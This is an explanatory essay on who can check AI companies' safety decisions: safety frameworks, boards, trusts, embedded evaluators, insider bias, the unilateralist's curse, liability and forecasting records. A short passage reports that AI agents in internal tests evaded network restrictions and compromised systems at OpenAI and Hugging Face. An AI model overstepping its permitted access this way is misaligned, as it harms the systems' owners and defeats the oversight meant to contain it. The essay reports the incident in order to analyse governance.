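# Outside Stakeholders, Boards and Employees as Checks on AI Companies' Safety Decisions

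## Who makes safety decisions in an AI company, and who can object

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build today's most capable AI models, known as frontier models. These companies mostly decide for themselves when to train a new model, when to let their own staff use it, and when to release, delay or withdraw it. These are all safety decisions, as is a company's decision to change its own safety rules. Governments have begun to write rules, but *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a conference presentation on company law, argues that the most consequential choices still happen inside corporations.

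A bad safety decision can harm people outside the company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers, among other risks, a single incident in which a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. The victims may not be OpenAI customers or shareholders, and may never have heard of the model. Economists call harm that falls on someone other than the person deciding an externality. Executives may take that harm seriously, and many say they do, but someone else has to be in a position to notice and object if they get it wrong.

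### A release decision, step by step

Suppose a company has trained a model and wants to sell access to it. Its engineers run evaluations, which test what the model can do, including dangerous tasks such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The tests measure stand-ins for the real danger. They can also miss abilities that users later draw out with better tools, so OpenAI treats a one-time result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Even at this stage, someone has to use judgement to choose the tests, decide how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities, and say how close to a danger threshold is too close.

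The company then compares the results with its safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required precautions. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted something similar, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may release a model that reaches "High" capability only once safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk of severe harm, and a model that reaches "Critical" capability needs such safeguards even during development. Much therefore depends on what the company's own people decide "sufficiently" means.

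They can also change the framework. Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. In the February 2026 rewrite, it dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Williams and Freund think this makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They worry about it less than others do, partly because they already doubted that the company would pause and partly because the commitment had always had an escape clause. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now build on these frameworks, but a framework is still largely a set of rules that a company writes for itself.

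Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews the evidence and can recommend release, more tests or stronger protections. The company's leadership then decides, and it may reject the recommendation. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts draft a Risk Report, which comes out every three to six months and covers the company's models together. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release.

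At Anthropic, the board of directors normally learns of a decision after the two executives have approved a Risk Report. They then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a say in who sits on the board. But both bodies must approve the report first if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models make the world dangerous anyway, so one more adds little danger. At OpenAI, a committee of the board oversees leadership's decisions. *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* quotes a passage from the company's original framework that made leadership the decision-maker and gave the board the right to reverse its decisions.

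A board's right to reverse a safety decision is weaker than it sounds, because the decision stands unless directors quickly overrule the executives who supply most of their information. The right is still better than having no option short of dismissing the chief executive.

On launch day the company publishes a system card, a document describing the tests and the safeguards, as Anthropic does with every release. Most people outside the company learn only then that there was a decision, when the model is already on sale. The company also chooses what the document contains. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded in an essay about his own company's reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Some omissions have good reasons, since publishing a full account of a model's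 weapons knowledge would be dangerous. At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the unredacted Risk Report, which means that many more people inside the company than outside it could spot a misleading gap.

A few outsiders get more information, and get it sooner. Apollo Research, which itself tests models for AI companies, writes in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outside testers often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Anthropic has set up a procedure for outside review of its Risk Reports. The reviewer gets the report within a week of the board receiving it and has 30 days to comment in public. But the company must use the procedure only if the trust asks for a review, or if a report both covers a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research and leaves out something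 important to judging the risk.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. Earlier decisions, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor, can make release almost inevitable. Some of the danger also arises before release. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and another company, Hugging Face. Apollo Research argues that no test of a finished model could have caught this, because it happened much earlier in development. Companies can also decide to hold back before release. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Amodei disclosed a delay in training.

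### Insiders, outsiders and the people in between

A company's insiders are its executives, directors and employees. Outsiders, or external stakeholders, are the other people and organisations that watch the company or are affected by it. They include regulators, courts, customers, investors, journalists, people who live near a data centre and, if an accident is large enough, nearly everyone.

Several checks are close to the line between inside and outside the company. An independent director is not employed by the company but is an insider, because they vote on its board and owe it legal duties. Trustees are harder to classify. Anthropic describes its trust as an independent body that works to hold the company to its mission, and the trustees are neither staff nor directors. But their powers come from the company's own governing documents, and they have access to the same information as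 the board. It makes most sense to group them with the board, as an inside check with some distance from the business.

Auditors and evaluators are outsiders even when the company pays them, though payment gives them a reason to keep the client happy. The newest kind, embedded evaluators, work inside the company with access like an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun to give such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic's conditions for independence include holding no equity in the company being evaluated. Companies use the term "embedded" for quite different arrangements. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access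 OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

Rosenbacke and colleagues judge an evaluator's independence by who employs them and can dismiss them. By that test, an evaluator embedded in an AI company remains an outsider as long as someone other than the company employs them and can dismiss them. Even then, there is a risk of capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the party it oversees.

Former employees are outsiders with inside knowledge, but that knowledge gradually goes out of date after they leave. Contracts can also keep them quiet. Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement clauses, which forbid people from criticising a company, in ways that would discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

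### What the law asks of directors

Directors owe the corporation and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of care and loyalty. Roughly, they must inform themselves before they decide and put the company's interests ahead of their own. Courts in Delaware, under whose law both Anthropic and OpenAI operate, have added a duty of oversight. A board must maintain some system for monitoring risks that are "mission-critical" to the business, and a board that does not try to do so breaches its duty of loyalty.

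*The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* describes this duty as one that requires directors to pay attention without specifying what they must conclude. Directors who receive a serious warning, discuss it properly and then vote to release the model have probably fulfilled it. The duty is also owed to the company, so it benefits outsiders only indirectly, when harming them would expose the company to lawsuits or lost business. The presentation argues that this indirect protection is expanding, because jury verdicts over harmful product design make consumer safety a risk that boards cannot dismiss.

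A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic has been one since 2021 and OpenAI since October 2025. Elon Musk's xAI was one for about a year before going back to being an ordinary corporation. Directors of a public benefit corporation can accept lower profits for the sake of safety and defend that choice as part of their job. But the legal form doesn't specify when they should do so or how much profit they should give up, so two boards with identical charters could lawfully make opposite decisions based on the same evaluation results.

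Because the law leaves directors a good deal of freedom, it matters whether anyone can hold them to account for how they use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish answerability, which means having to explain a decision, from accountability, which means that a failed explanation has consequences, such as a correction, compensation for the people harmed, a change in the institution or a penalty. A system card provides answerability, and so does a Risk Report, even one that names the executive who approved it. But the executive risks very little if no one who reads the report can act on it. Williams and Freund see this weakness in the current arrangements, in which the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

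### What a check needs

Rosenbacke and colleagues define "control" strictly. To have it, a person must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse course, and must have something to lose by failing to do so. People who can only warn, audit, publish or recommend do not have control because they lack stop authority, the power to halt a training run, a use or a release. Reversal may be the hardest part in AI. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can keep a copy. Objections to publishing weights therefore have to be raised before the release.

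A person in control needs four things to do what the definition describes: information, sound judgement of the risk, a motive to object, and the power to change the decision in time. Rosenbacke and colleagues have a slightly different list (authority, information, independence and accountability, with time as a limit on them all). Their own best example is a reason to list judgement separately from information. OpenAI's engineers had full access and saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but they did not grasp what it meant until an audit in July.

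People whose careers and savings depend on a technology may underrate its dangers, and people who have never worked with it may worry about the wrong ones. It also matters who decides when to stop. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That commitment may well be sincere, but as a check it depends entirely on what one company's leaders come to believe.

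The people an accident would hurt have the strongest reason to object, but they usually know the least. An employee may know a great deal but risk losing a job, or a fortune in shares, by speaking up. Factories have dealt with a small version of this problem. On a Toyota production line, any worker can pull a cord that stops the whole line. Nobody may punish them for it, and without that protection workers would seldom pull the cord.

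Many otherwise good checks fail because the people who object lack the power to change the decision. According to the account of the lawsuit *Raine v. OpenAI* in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, OpenAI's safety team asked for more time for red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its faults), and the company overrode the request in order to launch before a competitor. If that account is right, the team knew enough to object and was willing to, but this did not change the launch date. Outside assessors face the same difficulty. Apollo Research concedes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in actual decisions.

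Penalties imposed after a release can still influence the decision to release. A court that awards damages three years later cannot undo the release, but executives who expect such an award may decide differently if the penalty is large enough to matter to them and likely enough to take seriously. The threat is a much weaker deterrent against a catastrophe that would leave no functioning court to award damages or no solvent company to pay them.

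No single party has to meet all four requirements. An evaluator with access could pass its findings to a regulator who can forbid a release, and an employee's warning could reach a director with a vote. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that different parties currently hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, with no structure connecting them. A redaction, a delay or dependence on the company's goodwill can also undermine any handover between parties. The question is therefore which parties meet which requirements, and whether several of them together can provide a check that none could provide alone.

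## Why a company's own people may underrate its risks

An AI company's staff see more evidence about its models than anyone else does, so it isn't obvious that outsiders would judge the dangers better. People who want outside checks usually worry either that insiders misjudge how likely an accident is, or that they judge it correctly and go ahead anyway because most of the damage would fall on others. Independent review can correct a misjudgment, but it does little to stop a company that knows the risk and profits from taking it.

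### The argument for outside judgement

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training AI from human feedback, argued for outside oversight in October 2023, a month after Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy. He liked these policies and thought very good ones could cut the risk from AI perhaps tenfold. But he doubted that every developer would adopt one voluntarily, or that voluntary policies would get adequate oversight, and he wanted the public to demand more safety than developers were likely to offer. Even a tenfold cut could leave a lot of danger, and Christiano thought it reasonable to complain that a private company imposing a 1% risk of human extinction was not being "responsible".

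Anthropic could change that first policy by publishing the change and getting its board's approval. Christiano thought this would at least make the company decide deliberately, but he would have preferred effective independent oversight. His argument applies even if the directors are unbiased, because they could understand the risk perfectly well and still accept more of it than the public would.

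William Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024), doubts insiders' judgement. He worked at OpenAI for three years, on teams preparing to control AI systems more capable than their supervisors. He expects AI companies to face a series of decisions in which one option carries some risk of disaster, and he doesn't want them made only by people with vast amounts of money or power at stake. He thinks the problem would remain even without the money, because those who have worked hard to build a system and guard against its dangers "can't be trusted to really think critically about the possible downside risks". It is hard to look for ways a project could go badly wrong while believing in it.

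Saunders therefore wants people without a conflict of interest to take part in the decision, and independent reviewers to check a written case that examines the risks as rigorously as the benefits. He also wants a wide margin for error. Benefits 1.1 times as large as the downsides wouldn't justify going ahead, though benefits ten times as large might. In his ranking of evidence, a safety argument without independent review comes second to last, just above a general feeling that the system is probably fine.

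Saunders began to think about these principles while OpenAI was discussing its Preparedness Framework. The first draft didn't specify whether the company would release a model it knew to be at the "Critical" risk level. A senior executive asked Saunders, in effect, whether he couldn't imagine ever wanting to release one. The question was fair, since a very capable model might also prevent disasters, but leaving that option open would make the company's confidence in its own judgement the last safeguard. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment to reduce the risk before any such release, and OpenAI made one.

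In a 2026 essay on what outsiders can contribute to AI safety, the author finds it very plausible that, if a company does build an AI that takes over, many insiders will have sincerely believed it wouldn't, on flimsy and misleading evidence. The author worries most about an insular group making decisions very quickly with no external check. Staff who expect outsiders to scrutinise their claims have a reason to believe only what they can defend. The worry is plausible but unproven, since the author is unsure how poor the companies' judgement is and knows of no egregious examples.

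The same author guesses that insiders are 3 to 100 times more productive than outsiders at reducing the risks from their own company, at least at a reasonable company. Insiders have unpublished results, more computing power and permission to change how the company trains and uses its models. These advantages are a good reason for a worried engineer to take a job there, but a weaker reason to let the company assess its own work, because the people best able to reduce a risk may still underestimate it. The author also guesses that insiders are better placed to improve a company's beliefs, while outsiders are better placed to improve its incentives, partly because the company can't threaten outsiders' jobs or shares.

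### Who joins, and what the job does to them

A company's staff can rate its risks lower than outsiders do even if working there never changes anyone's mind. Suppose 100 engineers are qualified for a job. Half of them put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and half at 10%, so the average is 5.5%. If the company hires 40 of the less worried engineers and 10 of the more worried ones, its staff's average estimate is 2.8%. This is a selection effect, a difference in beliefs that comes from who joins, stays and gets promoted. Optimists may also have joined the companies earlier and gained more influence.

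Departures can widen the gap. Saunders says that many, and perhaps all, of the people who spoke up in that discussion against releasing Critical-risk models have left OpenAI. The online essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* also includes selective hiring among the ways a company could come to accept a large risk of extinction even if virtually all of its employees would prefer otherwise. This can happen without bad intent if enough employees honestly think the danger is small.

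Selection also brings in people who worry about the risks. Saunders went to OpenAI because he took the danger seriously, and the 2026 essay advises outsiders who want to reduce the risks from a reasonable company to join it. A commenter on *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* claims that most staff at the leading companies don't take their own bosses' warnings about extinction seriously. Another replies that this is normal, because leaders everywhere struggle to make employees believe specific things. If the first commenter is right, executives at these companies are more worried than their employees. Selection doesn't show whose view is accurate, because a company full of optimists will judge the risk well if the optimists are right.

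A treatment effect is a change in beliefs that comes from working at the company. Pay is the obvious cause. An employee whose shares will be worth millions after a successful release has a strong reason to hope the release is safe, and people often come to believe what they hope is true. Colleagues also influence beliefs. Qureshi, summarising an interview about Silicon Valley's culture for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label there, though people in technical safety work seem better insulated from this pressure.

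Secrecy may also make employees discount outside criticism. Daniel Ellsberg, the military analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, warned that people with access to secrets gradually stop learning from people without it, because they keep wondering whether the other person would give the same advice after seeing the secret material. An engineer who has seen a model's unpublished test results could similarly stop listening to a critic who argues from the public ones.

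A remedy for one of these effects may leave the others in place. A company could correct for selection by hiring sceptics, but they would be paid in the same shares and work among the same colleagues. An embedded evaluator who holds no equity avoids the financial pressure but still works alongside the company's staff every day. If the evaluator used to work for the company, selection may already have shaped their views.

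Outsiders have biases too. People who think AI is harmless rarely make a career of warning about it, so the organisations that do tend to be staffed by people who are already worried. Those staff have funders to satisfy and reputations that depend on the danger being real. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how young researchers working on AI risk can train, find funding and publish their own work without ever leaving the field's "ideological island". Evaluators may instead be biased in the companies' favour, because they often need the companies' permission, computing power and goodwill to do their work. Companies therefore need critics whose incentives differ from the companies' own and, ideally, from one another's.

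### Why people overrate the plans they choose

People who start with no bias still tend to overrate the plan they choose. The economist Eric Van den Steen showed in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (2004) that this happens to rational people who start with different beliefs. When they try to pick the action most likely to succeed, they are more likely to pick one whose chances they overestimate than one whose chances they underestimate.

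Suppose a company is comparing five ways of making a model safe. Each has a 50% chance of working, but the company doesn't know this. Its estimates are typically off by about ten percentage points, and are too high as often as too low. If the company picks the approach that looks best, that approach will on average look about 62% likely to work. Choosing this way produces an overestimate even when the company has reasoned well about each approach, because the highest estimate is usually one that chance has pushed up.

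A researcher with different starting beliefs might have picked another approach, and the researcher and the company would each think the other's choice overrated. They can still be useful to each other, because a person who didn't choose a plan has no particular tendency to overestimate it. This is a reason to have a plan assessed by someone who didn't choose it, and sometimes a different team in the same company would do.

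This kind of overoptimism doesn't necessarily go away with experience. In an earlier paper, *Skill or Luck?*, Van den Steen (2002) showed that the same mechanism leads people to attribute their successes to skill and their failures to bad luck more than an outsider would, which makes it harder for them to learn. A company that has released ten models without a catastrophe may credit its safeguards, when perhaps none of the ten could have caused one.

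These results are theoretical. They predict which way people will err about their own plans, but don't show how far AI companies err or whether outsiders do better in practice. The theory also applies to anyone who makes choices, including a regulator who has designed a licensing scheme and a campaigner who has spent years on a proposed ban.

### When any one company can go ahead

Too many harmful projects can go ahead even if nobody is biased on average. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes situations in which any one of several people or organisations can take an action that affects everyone. One example is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have introduced them. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin did, thinking that a few rabbits could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed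 large areas of farmland.

Suppose each of N firms estimates a project's true value to everyone, V, with some random error and goes ahead if its estimate is positive. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is smaller than x. If the project is harmful (V < 0), a single firm holds back with probability F(−V). If the errors are independent, all N firms hold back with probability F(−V)^N, and the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − F(−V)^N.

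Suppose V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. F(1) is about 0.84, so a firm on its own goes ahead 16% of the time. With five firms, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.84 to the fifth power, or about 0.42, so at least one goes ahead 58% of the time.

The firms in this model care only about the common good, and each is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. The harm arises because the most optimistic firm decides for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, treats self-interest and a general tendency to optimism as separate problems that would add to the harm.

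The 58% figure depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent, and Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that real decision-makers are likely to share some information. AI companies hire from one another and read much of the same research, so they will tend to make some of the same mistakes. The table keeps the true value at −1 and varies how the firms' errors are related and how the firms decide.

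| Who decides, and how | Chance that the harmful project goes ahead |
| --- | --- |
| One firm alone | 16% |
| Any one of five firms, independent errors | 58% |
| Any one of five firms, half the variance of the errors shared | 41% |
| Any one of five firms, identical errors | 16% |
| Majority vote of five firms, independent errors | 3% |
| Five firms act on the average of their independent estimates | 1% |

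As the firms' errors become more alike, the curse shrinks, and if all five make the same error, they are no more dangerous than one. But if every company relies on the same flawed test, they will all be wrong, and a vote among them won't help. The figures in the last two rows are so low because the firms combine independent estimates, whose errors partly cancel.

Outsiders can therefore help even if they judge less accurately than insiders. Suppose a company consults an outsider whose errors are independent of its own but typically twice as large. If the company gives the outsider's estimate a weight of one fifth, the chance that it goes ahead falls from 16% to 13%. This modest gain would be larger if the outsider had better information.

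Firms could also correct for the curse without talking to each other, by requiring a higher estimate before they act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate this threshold on the assumption that projects' true values vary around zero as much as the errors in firms' estimates do. If there are two firms, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and if there are four, only if it is above 1. When the project's true value is −1, the chance that at least one of four firms goes ahead is about 9% under this rule, instead of about 50%. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do such calculations reliably, so they also suggest deferring to laws, institutions or a majority vote.

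The simplest way to hold a vote on a project is to include only the organisations that could carry it out, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that this may skew the result, because some people never acquired the ability to do it because they thought it was a bad idea. In AI, a vote among frontier companies would leave out everyone who declined to start one because they considered the technology too dangerous, as well as the people the decision affects. But outsiders may lack relevant information, and sometimes nobody can safely give it to them. For example, people can't judge whether to publish a recipe for a weapon without knowing roughly what is in it.

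The model applies well to publishing a dangerous AI system's weights, because one company's decision makes the system available to everyone. It applies less well when each company sells access to its own system and can withdraw it, although Bostrom and colleagues think a milder form of the problem remains even for reversible actions.

Vetoes create the same problem in reverse. If a project's true value is +1 and each of five bodies can block it, there is a 58% chance that at least one will. Advocates of outside checks have to account for this, because if every regulator, court and evaluator could stop a release on its own, they would block many releases that do more good than harm.

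History also gives some reason for caution. Bostrom and colleagues concede that people who defied their contemporaries have often brought about progress, and that Ellsberg would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had deferred to others with access to them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. But Bostrom and colleagues also say that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so hostile to independent action that a little more of it helped. They also suggest that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included outsiders. An employee who wants to warn the public about a model is in a position similar to Ellsberg's.

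### When the company has the odds right

A company can make a decision that is bad for the world even when all its beliefs are correct. Suppose that releasing a model earns the company 10 and gives its users benefits worth 5. The model has a 2% chance of causing harm of 1,000, of which the company would bear 5%, or 50. The company's expected loss is 2% of 50, or 1, so it expects a net gain of 9. Society gains 15 but has an expected loss of 2% of 1,000, or 20, so it expects a net loss of 5.

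The company and its critics could agree on all these numbers and still disagree about the release. The release is worthwhile for the company unless the chance of harm exceeds 20%, but for society it stops being worthwhile at 1.5%. Better tests won't close this gap, because the company already knows the chance of harm. It needs a reason to care about the other 95% of the harm. This differs from the unilateralist's curse, in which everyone cares about the common good and the problem comes from their errors.

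The gap widens as accidents get worse. A bankrupt company has nothing more to lose, so *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* concludes that the end of the world is no worse for a company's financial interests than bankruptcy. If the company owns only 50, it still expects to gain 9 when the possible harm rises from 1,000 to 100,000.

Executives have reasons for caution beyond their company's finances. The worst accidents would kill them and their families too, and many of them care about strangers. But an executive's fear of dying doesn't grow with the number of other people at risk. Competition can also make that fear a weaker reason for caution, because an executive who expects a rival to build the same system may think that holding back would do little to keep them safe.

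The standard remedy is to make the company pay for the damage. In the example, the release would stop being profitable only if the company bore more than half of the harm. Making it bear all of the harm would deter some releases that benefit society, because the company doesn't receive the users' benefit of 5. If the chance of harm were 1.2%, the release would be worth 3 to society, but a fully liable company would expect to lose 2 and wouldn't go ahead.

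Liability also works only if the company believes in the risk. During the debate over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on AI safety, Anthropic suggested that relying on liability should appeal to honest sceptics, who could decline to guard against risks they didn't believe in "at their own peril". Saunders objected that other people would be in peril too. He expects the first AI catastrophe to happen because someone miscalculated the risk or didn't believe in it, rather than because someone calculated it correctly and ignored it for lack of liability.

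The example supports his point. Suppose the true chance of harm is still 2%, but the company sincerely estimates it at 0.5%. Even if it must pay for the full harm of 1,000, it expects to lose only 5 and earn 10, so it releases the model. It also believes the release benefits the public, since by its own figures society gains 10. The threat of a lawsuit won't stop this company unless someone can also persuade it that 0.5% is wrong. Otherwise, someone must have the power to block the release.

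## Whether outsiders judge the risks more accurately

A company that puts the chance of a disaster at 0.5% when it is really 2% needs someone to correct it. Outsiders can do this only if their estimates add information to the company's, and even an outsider with no stake in the answer may be badly wrong.

### Bias and noise

Bias is a tendency to err in one direction, and noise is scatter in both directions. A common way to score someone's estimates is the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between the estimates and the truth. It splits exactly into two parts:

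mean squared error = bias² + variance

Variance measures the noise. It is the square of the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a person's estimates typically fall from their own average.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident. An insider knows the model well but wants it to succeed, so their estimates average 7%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Their mean squared error is the square of their bias plus the square of their standard deviation, or 9 + 4 = 13. An outsider has no bias but has read only the published documents, so their standard deviation is 5 points and their mean squared error is 25. The insider is the better judge, despite the bias. If the company gives the outsider better access and their standard deviation falls to 3 points, their mean squared error falls to 9 and they become the better judge.

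The company could also average the insider's estimate with the first outsider's. If their errors are independent, the average has a bias of −1.5 and a variance of (4 + 25)/4 = 7.25, for a score of 9.5, almost as good as that of the outsider with better access.

The mean squared error weights overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally, which may be wrong when lives are at stake. Suppose the company should hold the model back if the risk is above 8%. The last column of the table shows how often each estimate would correctly lead it to do so, assuming normally distributed errors.

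| Whose estimate | Bias | Standard deviation | Mean squared error | Chance of correctly holding back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insider | −3 | 2 | 13 | 31% |
| Outsider with public documents | 0 | 5 | 25 | 66% |
| Outsider with better access | 0 | 3 | 9 | 75% |
| Average of the insider and the first outsider | −1.5 | 2.7 | 9.5 | 57% |

The outsider with the worst score makes the right call about twice as often as the insider. But if the true risk were 6%, this outsider would wrongly advise holding back about a third of the time, while the insider would almost never do so.

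Asking more people reduces noise but leaves any shared bias in place. Ten insiders with the same bias and independent noise would together score 9.4, and adding more insiders could never bring the score below 9. Ten of the poorly informed outsiders would together score 2.5. But if everyone knew that the insider's bias was exactly −3, they could add three points to the insider's estimate and get a score of 4. Outsiders are valuable in this example partly because nobody knows how biased the insiders are.

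The example assumes that outsiders are unbiased, and their forecasts of AI progress give some reason to doubt that.

### Who predicted AI progress best

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, by the writer Benjamin Todd (October 2026), compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records in past geopolitical forecasting tournaments, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected whatever the leaders promised in six months to arrive in six to 18 months would have done quite well.

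Some of the misses were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve an open maths problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem around 2054. OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Even Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. They had reached 94% by September.

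This is a good record for company leaders, but an imprecise one, because they mostly made remarks in interviews and essays, whereas superforecasters gave numbers for defined questions. For example, Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. His forecast is hard to score because he said "could" and the period he gave has years left to run.

In an older, more strictly scored tournament in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. On four tests of AI ability, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad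 by 2025.

Across all the questions, however, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. In 2024, machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes. The median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Experts on both AI and green technology had expected more from their own field than superforecasters did, but they were more accurate about AI and less accurate about carbon capture. Enthusiasm for a technology therefore doesn't show whether a forecast is right.

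The tournament also supports combining estimates, because the participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But combining forecasts helps much less when everyone errs in the same direction, as most forecasters did about AI.

### Predicting capabilities and predicting danger

A company leader could correctly predict that a model will find software flaws better than any human, yet misjudge whether criminals will get hold of it, whether its safeguards will work and how quickly others will repair the flaws. Enthusiasm could cause both the correct prediction and the misjudgments, because someone who believes strongly in a project may expect it to work soon and to do little harm.

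The institute found that its most accurate participants did not share a view of the long-term risks. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero. Company leaders' good record of predicting AI progress is therefore weak evidence that they are right about its dangers.

But people who expect AI to stay weak will also consider it less dangerous. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance that by 2050 AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 1% if AI progressed slowly until 2030 and 5% if it progressed rapidly. Outsiders who underestimated the pace of progress may therefore have underestimated the risk too.

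### Do outsiders see more danger?

In the 2026 survey, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the American public answered the same questions, including how likely an AI-driven event is to kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. If outsiders in general saw dangers that specialists overlook, the public's estimate should have been the highest.

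The public was less optimistic about AI's overall effect. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that 42.0% of the public expected it to be positive for the United States over 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. Superforecasters were the most positive about AI and also the most likely to expect a major accident. These views are compatible, since a technology can do a great deal of good and still kill people, so a survey of general attitudes doesn't measure how likely people think a disaster is.

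Outsiders who seek out the subject can be far more worried than AI researchers. At a public event at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control at 40–60%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares this with a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median answer to nearly the same question was 5%. People choose to attend such events, so their answers are weak evidence of what the public thinks. But they do suggest that a company or a regulator could get almost any answer by choosing which outsiders to consult.

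Experts who study the question closely also disagree widely. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes another of the institute's projects, in which 22 people looked for near-term questions whose answers would most change their minds. The concerned participants, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. At least one group's estimate must be far off, and it may take decades to find out which.

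Some researchers conclude that such numbers are worthless. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that nobody has past data to calibrate an estimate of the risk from human-level AI. That is a strong objection to treating 20% or 0.12% as a measurement. It applies less to smaller accidents, which leave a record. A company that releases a model has also in effect decided that the risk is low enough, whether or not anyone writes down a number.

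### Company researchers and academics

A better test of the argument about insiders would compare people who work at AI companies with similar people who don't. The institute's expert panel includes computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from industry. *Introducing LEAP* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports 408 comparisons between pairs of these groups, of which 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. So people in industry did not expect noticeably faster or slower progress than the others. But these questions were about AI's progress, and only 20 of the panel's 76 industry members worked at one of five leading AI companies.

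In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how much they agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Industry respondents averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and AI safety researchers 1.57.

Fewer than 20 respondents came from industry, so the 0.3 gap between them and the academics could easily be due to chance. The order of the scores fits the view that working in industry makes people less worried, but industry respondents were less inclined than academics to say that safety work wastes time. The safety researchers' much lower score is less likely to be due to chance, but most of them came from a fellowship for people who want to work on AI safety, so it may only reflect who applied.

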